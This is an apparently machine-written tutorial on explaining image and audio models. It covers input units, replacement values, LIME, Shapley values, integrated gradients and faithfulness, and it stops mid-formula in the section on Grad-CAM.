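# Explaining AI models that work with images, sound and other non-tabular data

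## What an explanation of a model is, and why images and sound change it

An explanation of an AI model is an account, made for a person, of why a trained model gave the output it did. Researchers call the field that produces these accounts explainable AI or interpretability, and most use the two names interchangeably. Explanations are needed because a neural network computes its answer through millions or billions of multiplications, and the intermediate numbers have no labels. A doctor, a loan officer or an engineer looking for a fault may have good reason to ask what the answer is based on.

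Explainable AI began with tabular data. Sun, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the field back to the 2000s, when limited structured data favoured models such as decision trees, which a person can read directly. Images, audio and video are different types of data, or modalities, and the ways people learned to explain models of tables work poorly for them.

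### The loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applications between 0 and 1. Its table has four columns: income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. The average applicant gets 0.50 and one particular applicant gets 0.75. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output, and here it might read: income +0.30, debt −0.15, years in job +0.05, missed payments +0.05. The four scores add up to 0.25, which is the gap between this applicant and the average. (Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, are one common way to compute them.)

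A loan officer can read "income +0.3" without any training. The column has a name and means the same thing in every row. There is also an obvious way to remove its information, which is to substitute the average income and run the model again. This matters because "+0.3" is a comparison with what the model would have given had the income been missing or ordinary. Text roughly meets the same conditions, since a word has a dictionary meaning and anyone can delete it.

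### A photograph and a recording

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. With three colour values each, that makes 150,528 numbers. If every pixel is treated as a column in a table, its only name is its position in the image, e.g. row 113, column 87. That position may hold part of a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, the ear moves to another position although nothing in the scene has changed.

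It is also hard to define what it means for a pixel to be absent. Every position in a photograph holds some colour, so no value means "missing". Replacing a pixel with black doesn't solve this, because black is also a colour, and a black dot on a white dog may itself affect the output. Removing one pixel also changes almost nothing, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. If all 50,176 pixels shared a contribution of 0.25 equally, each would get about 0.000005, and nobody can act on a list of such numbers.

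A ten-second recording at 16,000 measurements per second holds 160,000 numbers. A single measurement has no pitch and can't be heard on its own, and the instant 4.2 seconds in has no fixed meaning from one recording to the next. Blanking out part of a recording with silence creates a sudden gap, which is itself an audible event. Sounds also overlap in a way that objects in photographs mostly don't. A speaker and a passing car can be heard at the same time, so cutting out that stretch of the recording removes both.

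Anyone explaining a model of such data therefore has to choose the input units and their replacements, both of which were already fixed for the loan table. An input unit is a part of the input that receives a score, such as an image region, a time segment or a sound source. A replacement is whatever fills the gap when a unit is removed.

### How pictures and sounds enter a model

An obvious candidate for the input unit is the piece the model itself works on. Many image models use a design called the vision transformer, described in Google Research's *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*. The model divides the image into a grid of square patches, strings the pixel values of each patch into one long vector, and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix. It then adds a learned code for the patch's position, because the network otherwise has no information about where the patch came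 from. The resulting vector is a token. A piece of a word becomes a token in much the same way.

An image of height H and width W, divided into patches with sides of s pixels, gives HW/s² tokens. With 16-pixel patches, the 224 by 224 photograph gives 196 tokens. *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that models use patches instead of single pixels to limit computation. Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention, which compares every token with every other. That makes 38,416 pairs for 196 tokens, but would make about 2.5 billion if each of the 50,176 pixels were a token.

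Audio models usually convert sound into a picture first. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. The system takes the waveform at 16,000 measurements per second and divides it into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 measurements), each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. For each window, it computes the energy in 128 frequency bands. These values form one column of a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing energy. Ten seconds of sound give about 1,000 columns. An encoder network then condenses the spectrogram to one token per 40 milliseconds, or 250 tokens for the ten seconds.

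A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, and an audio-language model does the same with sound. The usual build has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes in two lines:

X = E(I)
Z = P(X)

The encoder E turns the image I into tokens X. The projector P, a comparatively small learned mapping, converts these into vectors Z of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives Z along with the user's question and writes the answer. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) calls this arrangement the established one for multimodal models and uses a projector of only two layers. In the system that *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) examines, reserved tokens mark where the projected sound goes in the row of word vectors. Once there, a slice of sound is a vector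 of the same length as a piece of a word, and the language model applies the same operations to both.

A score for each token is only roughly a score for each piece of the picture, for several reasons, the first of which is that tokens are coarse. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to leave 256 tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so token scores cannot locate the evidence more finely than that. The small audio-language model in *Mizar* (2026) cuts the spectrogram into patches as if it were a photograph, but then merges all the frequencies at each moment, which leaves 126 tokens for 20 seconds of audio. A low hum and a high whistle that sound together end up in one token. Users of Google DeepMind's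 newer Gemma 4 can choose a budget of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, so the same photograph can be divided quite differently on two runs.

Each token corresponds to a place in the image, but it may also hold context that the encoder mixed in from other places (*ConvCue*, 2026). A high score on the top-left token is therefore weak evidence that the top-left pixels mattered.

*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the speech encoder as a bottleneck, because the language model receives only the encoder's compressed version of the speech. If the encoder discards the speaker's tone of voice, an explanation of the language model alone will not reveal the loss.

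Some models no longer have this design. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model without encoders, in which a single matrix multiplication (plus position codes and some rescaling) prepares the image, and a projection of the raw signal prepares the sound. Fan and colleagues removed the main encoder from a speech model and fed in spectrogram patches almost directly. On public test sets, the average share of wrong words was 7.1 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for the version that kept its pretrained encoder. On in-house tests, the relative gap shrank from 11.3 to 3.8 per cent with ten times the training data. In such a model, the language model's own layers do the encoding, so an explainer can no longer inspect a finished description of the image before it is combined with the text.

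### Three questions behind "why"

Suppose an app for bird-watchers labels a photograph "robin". The user may want to know which part of the photograph mattered, such as the bird's red breast or the garden fence behind it. Someone auditing the app may want to know what the model represents internally, and whether any of it corresponds to red breast feathers. A third person may ask what would have changed the output. These questions suit different forms of answer.

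| Question | Form for an image | Form for a sound |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | A heatmap, i.e. an attribution drawn over the picture | A heatmap over the spectrogram, or a clip that keeps only the parts that counted |
| What does the model represent inside? | A named internal feature, e.g. "red breast feathers" | A named internal feature, e.g. "rising whistle" |
| What would have changed the output? | An altered picture: the same bird with a brown breast | An altered recording: the same song at a lower pitch |

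An internal feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activity using only a few features at a time. An explanation in words can answer any of the three questions, and a vision-language model will readily write a paragraph about why it chose "robin". But that paragraph is another output of the model, and nothing in how the model is built guarantees that the paragraph describes the computation behind the label.

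Explanations can mislead when people take an answer to one question as an answer to another. A heatmap on a bird's breast shows a location, but not whether the colour, texture or outline mattered. Recolouring the feathers would separate the effect of colour from the other two. Similarly, a feature for red feathers may be active in the model without influencing the label. Testing its influence requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal value and checking whether the output changes.

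*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts methods by how they reach the explanation: through association, intervention or counterfactual (an imagined alternative input). Methods that address the same one of the three questions can fall into different groups under this scheme. For example, one can draw a heatmap by reading off the model's internal activity, which is association, or by covering regions of the image one at a time, which is intervention. The two heatmaps may look alike but rest on different evidence.

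### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Either property can occur without the other, and they warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst of all. Their example was a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of what the prediction is based on.

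Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about text models, but their argument does not depend on text. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. Their approval only shows that they find it plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Even degrees are hard to establish because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

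An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, as an example from brain scans shows. One widely used collection contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and the task is to identify which of three types of tumour a slice shows. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) report in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that earlier work found the type to be predictable from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. If a classifier scored well by recognising only the level of the slice, a heatmap that highlighted the tumour would seem plausible to a radiologist but would misrepresent what the classifier had used.

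Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Feature salience* that heatmaps tend to follow whatever stands out in a picture, which could explain why the patch would land on the tumour even if the model made no use of it. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark lay on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the answer. In the second it lay on half of each, and in the third there was none. All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in the test pictures, whichever classifier they were explaining. The presence of a watermark accounted for over 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, while its link to the answer during training accounted for at most 3 per cent.

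The classifiers trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermarks probably did affect their outputs, and highlighting them may not be entirely wrong. But the result still shows that a highlighted feature is not necessarily one the model has learned to rely on. A heatmap could likewise highlight a tumour that shows up brightly on a scan, even if the model has not learned to rely on it.

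Akter and colleagues showed that a heatmap can highlight the tumour more often without more reliably marking the pixels that drive the classifier's output. They trained a second version of their classifier with the added objective that its heatmap should shift with the picture when the picture is flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of images, up from 27 per cent. But of three tests of whether the highlighted pixels drove the output, one improved, one got worse and one stayed level. They did not show or claim that their own classifier ignored the tumours.

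A heatmap on a tumour can be right, but nobody could tell it by eye from the false one imagined above. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports a scan on which the model was fully confident of a tumour and the heatmap highlighted the lesion. When the researchers covered the top tenth of the highlighted pixels, the model's confidence fell by 0.65. This is good evidence that the heatmap was right for that scan, although covering pixels also produces an unusual picture, which may itself lower the model's confidence.

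### Why pictures and sounds persuade

Any explanation can seem plausible without being true of the model, but the risk is arguably greater with images and sound. "Income +0.3" is a bare claim, and a sceptical loan officer can dispute it. A heatmap is laid over the scan itself, so a radiologist can see that there is a tumour under the bright patch. The radiologist can easily take this as confirmation that the model used the tumour, which is a different claim. The heatmap also shows only a location. The viewer supplies the reason from medical knowledge, usually a sensible one, and then credits the model with it.

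*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the effect an "illusion of interpretability" and considers it most dangerous when the map agrees with clinical intuition. A map that highlights a surgical staple or a pen mark at least prompts somebody to investigate. Common ways of scoring explanations make the problem worse. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the highlights match ones people drew. For a scan, that would be overlap with the radiologist's outline of the tumour. The paper objects that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

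The same problem arises with sound. If the label "dog barking" is explained with a clip of a dog barking, the listener recognises the bark and has no reason to doubt that it led to the label. But the model may have responded to the echo of the yard, which is also in the clip and which few listeners would notice.

Some researchers already limit what they claim for heatmaps. In *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs*, the team checked whether its heatmaps fell on anatomically sensible parts of the jaw. They called this an exploratory plausibility check and said it could not prove which features the model had used.

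## Choosing the parts to score and what to put in their place

Explanation software has default settings for which parts of the input to score and what to replace them with, so people often make both choices without noticing. Changing either one can change the attribution, even if the model stays the same.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. For an image, the steps are:

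1. Divide the image into superpixels, i.e. connected regions of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies. In each one, leave a random selection of superpixels visible and paint over the rest. Record the copy as a string of ones (visible) and zeros (painted over).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and note its score for the label in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
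5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's scores from the ones and zeros. The coefficient of each superpixel is its attribution.

In the last step, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its string of ones and zeros, f(z) is the classifier's score, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of superpixels in the explanation small. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

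Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. After seeing ten of its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible clue, and 25 did after seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures.

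The original paper used grey paint in step 2. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives the superpixel's own average colour as the default, and *GLIME* (2023) lists black, a blurred copy and the average as common choices. Two heatmaps labelled "LIME" may therefore have been made with different replacements.

### Units for pictures

Scoring single pixels gives the finest detail. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scored the pixels of a retinal photograph for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were concentrated on a few apparent lesions and were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the model responded to the boundary. One score per lesion would have hidden this pattern. But pixel scores have to come from the model's gradients (described below), because removing one pixel at a time barely changes the model's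 output. The viewer must also work out which object the highlighted pixels belong to.

Superpixels usually follow visible outlines, so a person can name what they show, such as an ear, a fence or a patch of snow. As with the heatmap on the robin's breast, a region's score can't separate colour from texture, and some properties aren't confined to a region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

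A segmentation algorithm also draws the outlines without using the classifier. If it puts a white dog and the snow behind it in one segment, no later step can divide the credit between them. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies this problem on document images. Grouping similar pixels on a scanned page is unlikely to produce words, lines or table cells, which are the parts a reader would want scored.

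Square patches cut through objects regardless of their outlines, so a patch may hold half an eye and some background. But they can match the tokens of a vision transformer, so the explainer can remove a patch without painting anything over it.

### Units for sound

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) adapts LIME to sound. The resulting method, SLIME, can score time segments, frequency bands, or boxes that cover a stretch of time and a range of frequencies.

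They used time segments to examine two detectors of singing, a decision tree with 71.4 per cent accuracy and a random forest (a vote among many trees) with 76.3 per cent. They divided each one-second clip into ten segments of 100 milliseconds, about the shortest that a listener can make out. One clip contained singing only in the first four segments, and another only in the last four. Both models correctly detected a voice in both clips. But in each clip, only one of the tree's three most influential segments contained singing, compared with two of the forest's three in the first clip and all three in the second. Listening to other clips had already suggested that the tree was responding to the onsets of instruments. Two clips are a small sample, but they cast doubt on whether the tree was relying on the singing, which its accuracy figure had not done.

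Time segments show when something mattered, but not which of several overlapping sounds it was. Frequency bands can separate a low hum from a high whistle, but don't show when either occurred. Boxes in time and frequency narrow down both, but a sung or bowed note has energy at several separate frequencies at once, so it is spread over many boxes. Each of those boxes may also contain energy from other instruments.

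Separated sources avoid this problem. The method of *audioLIME* (2020) first runs a source separator, a program that estimates what each instrument or voice contributed to the recording. It then makes the altered copies by mixing some of these tracks back together and leaving others out. (Other methods train a network to produce a mask over the spectrogram.)

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested audioLIME with a planted clue. They trained networks to tell guitar from piano on clips in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. Accuracy was 99.9 per cent on new clips with the same pairing and 12.6 per cent when the drums accompanied the piano instead. In that second test, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important source in over 99 per cent of the clips that the networks labelled "guitar".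 The result was nearly the same whether audioLIME used the true instrument tracks or estimates from two kinds of separator.

Such a strong clue would probably survive a fairly poor separation, but weaker ones may not. If some of the singer's voice leaks into the piano track, the piano's score includes the effect of the voice. The separator's categories also limit which sounds can be scored individually. Spleeter, one of the separators that Haunschmid and colleagues used, splits music into vocals, drums, bass, piano and "other", so a guitar and a violin would share a score. And a high score for the drums doesn't show whether the rhythm, the loudness or the timbre mattered.

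For speech recognition, natural units to score are the stretches of time that each word or phoneme (the smallest sound that distinguishes one word from another) takes up. The model's output is a series of words, so each written word needs its own attribution. Scoring these stretches can show whether the model wrote "ship" because of the sound of that word or because of the words around it, but it cannot separate the speaker's accent from background noise in the same stretch. In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier adaptation of LIME to phonemes required segmenting the audio by hand and making many altered copies, and that cutting pieces out of speech breaks its continuity.

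### Shapley values and the snow

Shapley values, like LIME's regression, can turn the scores of altered copies into an attribution. They suit a small example because every step is visible. Suppose a photograph has three regions: the animal (A), the snow (B) and the animal's collar (C). The classifier's score for "wolf" is 0.90 for the whole picture. The explainer runs the classifier on all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions, first replacing the hidden regions with grey and then with blur.

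| Visible regions | Score with grey fill | Score with blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Take the grey column first. Showing the animal on its own raises the score by 0.30, but showing it when the snow is already visible raises it by 0.60. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the regions could appear. For n regions, the value of region i is

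φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only S is visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Three regions can be added in six orders. The animal comes first in two of them and adds 0.30 each time. It adds 0.60 in the one order where it comes second after the snow, and 0.40 in the one where it comes second after the collar. It comes last in the other two and adds 0.60 each time. The six numbers sum to 2.80, so their average is about 0.47. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for the snow and 0.02 for the collar. Before rounding, the three values sum to 0.80, which is the gap between the full picture (0.90) and the empty one (0.10).

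Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this use of Shapley values SHAP. They proved that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the values sum to the gap, an absent unit gets zero, and a unit's value never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties. An unpenalised linear fit to the eight grey scores, with equal weights, gives 0.475, 0.325 and 0.025. These are close to the Shapley values, but the fitted model predicts 0.85 for the full picture, whose real score is 0.90.

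Lundberg and Lee also showed how to repair the regression. The penalty goes, and a copy with s of the n units visible gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

The weight is infinite when all or none of the parts are visible, so the fitted model must match the scores in those two cases exactly. With these weights, the regression gives the Shapley values. This procedure is called Kernel SHAP.

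A Shapley value still combines a part's own effect and its joint effects with other parts in one number. Alone, the animal adds 0.30 and the snow adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80. The Shapley rule shares out the extra 0.30, so a reader who sees only "snow 0.32" can't tell that some of that value depends on the animal also being present.

### The same model with a different replacement

In the blur column, hiding region B has no effect because blurred snow is a smooth white area that still looks like snow. Every score without B therefore equals the score with it. We assume that blur hides the animal and the collar as effectively as grey did. The animal now adds 0.60 in every order, the snow's value falls from 0.32 to 0, and the collar's small value also falls to 0. The values total 0.60 because the empty picture already scores 0.30.

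Both calculations are correct and use the same model, but they compare the snow with different replacements. Using grey measures what the snow adds compared with a flat grey area, while using blur measures what its fine detail adds compared with a white smear. Together, the results suggest that this classifier relies on the snow's whiteness and not its texture. Someone who saw only the blur result could wrongly conclude that the background played no part. LIME's default replaces each patch with its average colour, which for snow is also nearly white, so a user who kept that default could make the same mistake.

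### Inputs unlike the training data

Blurring part of an image can leave too much of the evidence in place. Covering it with a plain colour can introduce a feature the model rarely saw in training, since few training photographs contain flat black squares. Training puts little constraint on what a model does with such unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The score may then drop because of the squares themselves rather than the loss of what they cover.

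In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that slides small filters across the picture. When they blacked out random patches, its answers drifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, a picture of a flatworm was labelled "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of black squares resembles. With a quarter of the picture gone, most of the changed answers had little to do with the original content. The label often changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first.

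The choice of fill colour also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would.

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill for hidden patches, because it takes a list of tokens and can run on a shorter list. When Jain and colleagues deleted the hidden patches' tokens, the transformer mostly kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the answer changed, the new one was usually related. LIME's results no longer depended on a fill colour. This consistency alone doesn't make them right, but they were also better than random explanations at predicting which patches would change the transformer's answer. The deletion has to happen before the tokens exchange information, or the remaining ones will already contain traces of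 the missing patches.

ResNet-50 also improved when Jain and colleagues retrained it on pictures with half the patches missing. But an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original, so retraining mainly helps developers who can deploy the new version.

### Comparing replacements

| Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Black or grey | Adds hard-edged shapes; hardly alters a region that was already that colour |
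| Average colour of the region | Removes texture but keeps the colour |
| Blur | Removes detail but keeps colour and broad shape |
| Generated filling | May paint back what was there; depends on a second model |
| Dropping patches | Works only with token-based models; limited to the patch grid |
| Silence | Creates a sudden gap; a value of zero may not mean silence |
| Noise | Adds a sound of its own |
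| Another recording | Brings in new content, so one sample is not enough |

A generative model can fill a removed region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses this filling in place of LIME's grey and leaves the rest of the method unchanged, and *Inpainting Insights* proposes photorealistic fillings for the same purpose. The altered copies look more like real photographs than grey-filled ones do. But a generator given a wolf and a strip of snow will probably paint more snow, so region B would again get a score near zero.

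Whether that is a fault depends on what "missing" should mean. Lundberg and Lee define the score with a unit missing as the average score over everything that unit might have contained, given the parts that are still visible. Averaging the scores over many samples from a good generator approximates this. If anyone would expect snow around the animal, seeing it adds no information, so a value near zero is correct under this definition. But it is the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier would fail on a wolf in a meadow.

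Computing that average exactly is rarely possible. One shortcut fills the gap with samples from the training data, chosen without regard to the parts still visible. For sound, this means inserting the matching stretch from many other recordings and averaging the scores. A cruder shortcut uses a single average value. Lundberg and Lee show that this is justified only if the units are independent and the model is linear. Neither condition holds when a deep network processes a photograph, because neighbouring parts of the photograph are related and the network is nonlinear.

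Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, compared values that SLIME can substitute for the parts of a spectrogram it hides, using a network that detects singing. They built spectrograms with ten time segments, placed singing in three of them, and kept the 656 in which the network correctly detected a voice. They then checked whether SLIME's top three segments were the three with singing. All three matched in about 34 per cent of clips with the clip's average value, 23.9 per cent with zero, 18.4 per cent with noise and 7.2 per cent with the lowest value in the clip. A random choice would match less than 1 per cent of the time. If two correct segments out of three are enough, the first three replacements perform similarly, at 84, 81 and 80 per cent, while the lowest value reaches 63 per cent.

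Mishra and colleagues suggest that near-silence did worst because the network is more sensitive to some fills than to others, so filling a segment is not the same as removing it. They also point out that zero on a spectrogram's logarithmic scale can be louder than the quiet passages it replaces. Their test assumes that the network used all the singing, but it could have detected a voice from one segment. The ranking is useful for this network but may not hold for others. The choice of replacement also affects the results of tests that check a heatmap by removing parts of the input.

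### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input value changed very slightly. It needs no replacement value, but it can miss large effects. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

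Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For input value i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. For any number of inputs, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).

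In integrated gradients, the baseline serves as the replacement. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for images, because it shows no object and the model's score for it is close to zero. Points along the path are then darker copies of the same photograph, which are closer to a classifier's training images than a picture with holes in it. But the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so a pixel that is already black gets exactly zero, even if it belongs to a black wolf. With a white baseline, the whitest snow would get zero instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) covers several baselines and the assumption behind each.

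Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

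### Explaining speech recognition without removing anything

Ranjan and colleagues published a method in June 2026, called LEAF-X, that works out which moments of a recording a speech recogniser used for each word without removing any of the sound. As the recogniser writes a token, each of its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) spreads a total weight of 1 over the T time frames of the recording. LEAF-X measures how widely each head spreads its weight, using the entropy

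H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ

where aₜ is the weight on frame t. The head then counts in proportion to (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ), with τ an adjustable setting. With 100 frames and τ = 1, a head that divides its attention equally among four frames counts 0.70. One that covers 50 frames counts 0.15, and one that covers all 100 counts nothing. The method averages the heads in each layer with these weights and then combines the layers into a single score per frame.

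Focused attention may not affect the output. Two optional steps address this. The first multiplies the attention by the gradient of the word's probability. The second switches off the audio attention in each layer in turn and gives more weight to layers where this hurts the prediction.

Ranjan and colleagues compared the full LEAF-X method with others on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On a test that removes the highest-ranked frames, where lower is better, LEAF-X scored 0.45, integrated gradients 0.65, SHAP 0.68 and LIME 0.72. LEAF-X's top frames also overlapped more with the word's actual position than LIME's did (0.72 against 0.55), although a rival attention-based method scored 0.73. These scores are rescaled across the methods, so their order means more than the gaps between them. The first test masks parts of the sound, so it has the same problem of choosing what to put in their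 place. Ranjan and colleagues say LEAF-X can support audits but is not a guarantee.

### Cost

Exact Shapley values for n units need 2ⁿ runs of the model. Three regions need 8 runs and ten need 1,024. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, ten units take about 10 seconds, 20 take nearly three hours and 50 take over 350,000 years. (Whole modalities can also serve as units, and a picture with a question needs only four runs.)

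With more units, the explainer has to sample combinations. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports LIME defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so a second run can give a different answer. Results can also vary when there are few units. Mishra and colleagues repeated SLIME five times on the same clips, with ten segments each, and found that the top three segments stabilised only at around 50,000 random copies. Ten segments have 1,024 combinations, so running each one once would have taken fewer runs and left no sampling error. Haunschmid and colleagues did this with their four to six sound sources, which needed 16 to 64 runs.

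The computation needed for integrated gradients doesn't grow with the number of units in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the correct total. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. The basic form of LEAF-X needs one ordinary run of the model, and its layer-by-layer check adds at most one run per layer for each token.

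### Rules for choosing

The parts to score should be the coarsest units that can answer the question. To find out whether the bird-watching app relies on the bird or the garden fence, two regions drawn by hand are better than 50 superpixels, and four runs cover every combination of keeping or replacing them. Pixel-level scores are useful when the evidence is finely detailed, as with small lesions.

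Looking at the units, or listening to them, before computing anything can show whether one contains part of another. If guitar is audible in the drum track, the drums' score will also include the guitar's effect.

The next step is to run the model with every unit replaced. In the snow example, the score was 0.10 with grey and 0.30 with blur, an early sign that blur had left some evidence in place. A model may also give the label a high score when the input contains nothing useful, so a second replacement is worth trying before choosing between these explanations.

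If the model accepts a shorter list of tokens, dropping patches is a good first choice. Otherwise, it is better to try at least two replacements with different weaknesses, such as grey and a generated filling. A region's high rank is more reliable if it holds under both replacements than if it depends on which one is used. Where the rankings disagree, comparing what each replacement left behind may show which property of the region the model used.

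A published heatmap or clip should come with a list of the parts scored, what replaced them and the number of runs. Without these details, readers can't tell what a score of 0.32 for the snow was measured against.

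## Making heatmaps and testing them against the model

LIME and Shapley values need many runs of a model on altered inputs. The heatmap methods in this section use values from inside the network during a single run, so they are much faster and don't require choosing what to put in place of removed parts of the input. The usual test of a heatmap does require this choice, because it removes the parts the heatmap highlights.

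### Plain gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to one particular image I₀:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

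Here S is the score for the chosen class, and w holds one slope for each number in the image. To make the map:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score for the chosen class.
2. Compute the slopes by backpropagation, the procedure used in training, but carry it back to the pixels.
3. For each pixel, ignore the signs of the three colour slopes and keep the largest.

A pixel with slopes of 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 gets 0.07 on the map. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass. As with any plain gradient, a pixel whose effect has levelled off gets zero.

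The formula depends on the class, so the map for "dog" should differ from the map for "cat". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that in practice the two often look almost the same. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) reports the same problem for several gradient methods, including integrated gradients.

### Grad-CAM

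Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to separate the classes better. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. Filters this deep tend to respond to things like object parts, and the grid still shows roughly where those things are in the picture.

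Grad-CAM first gives each feature map k a weight for class c:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for class c before the network converts its scores into probabilities, Aₖ(i, j) is the response at one grid position, and Z is the number of positions. The weight is therefore the average slope over the grid. The heatmap is
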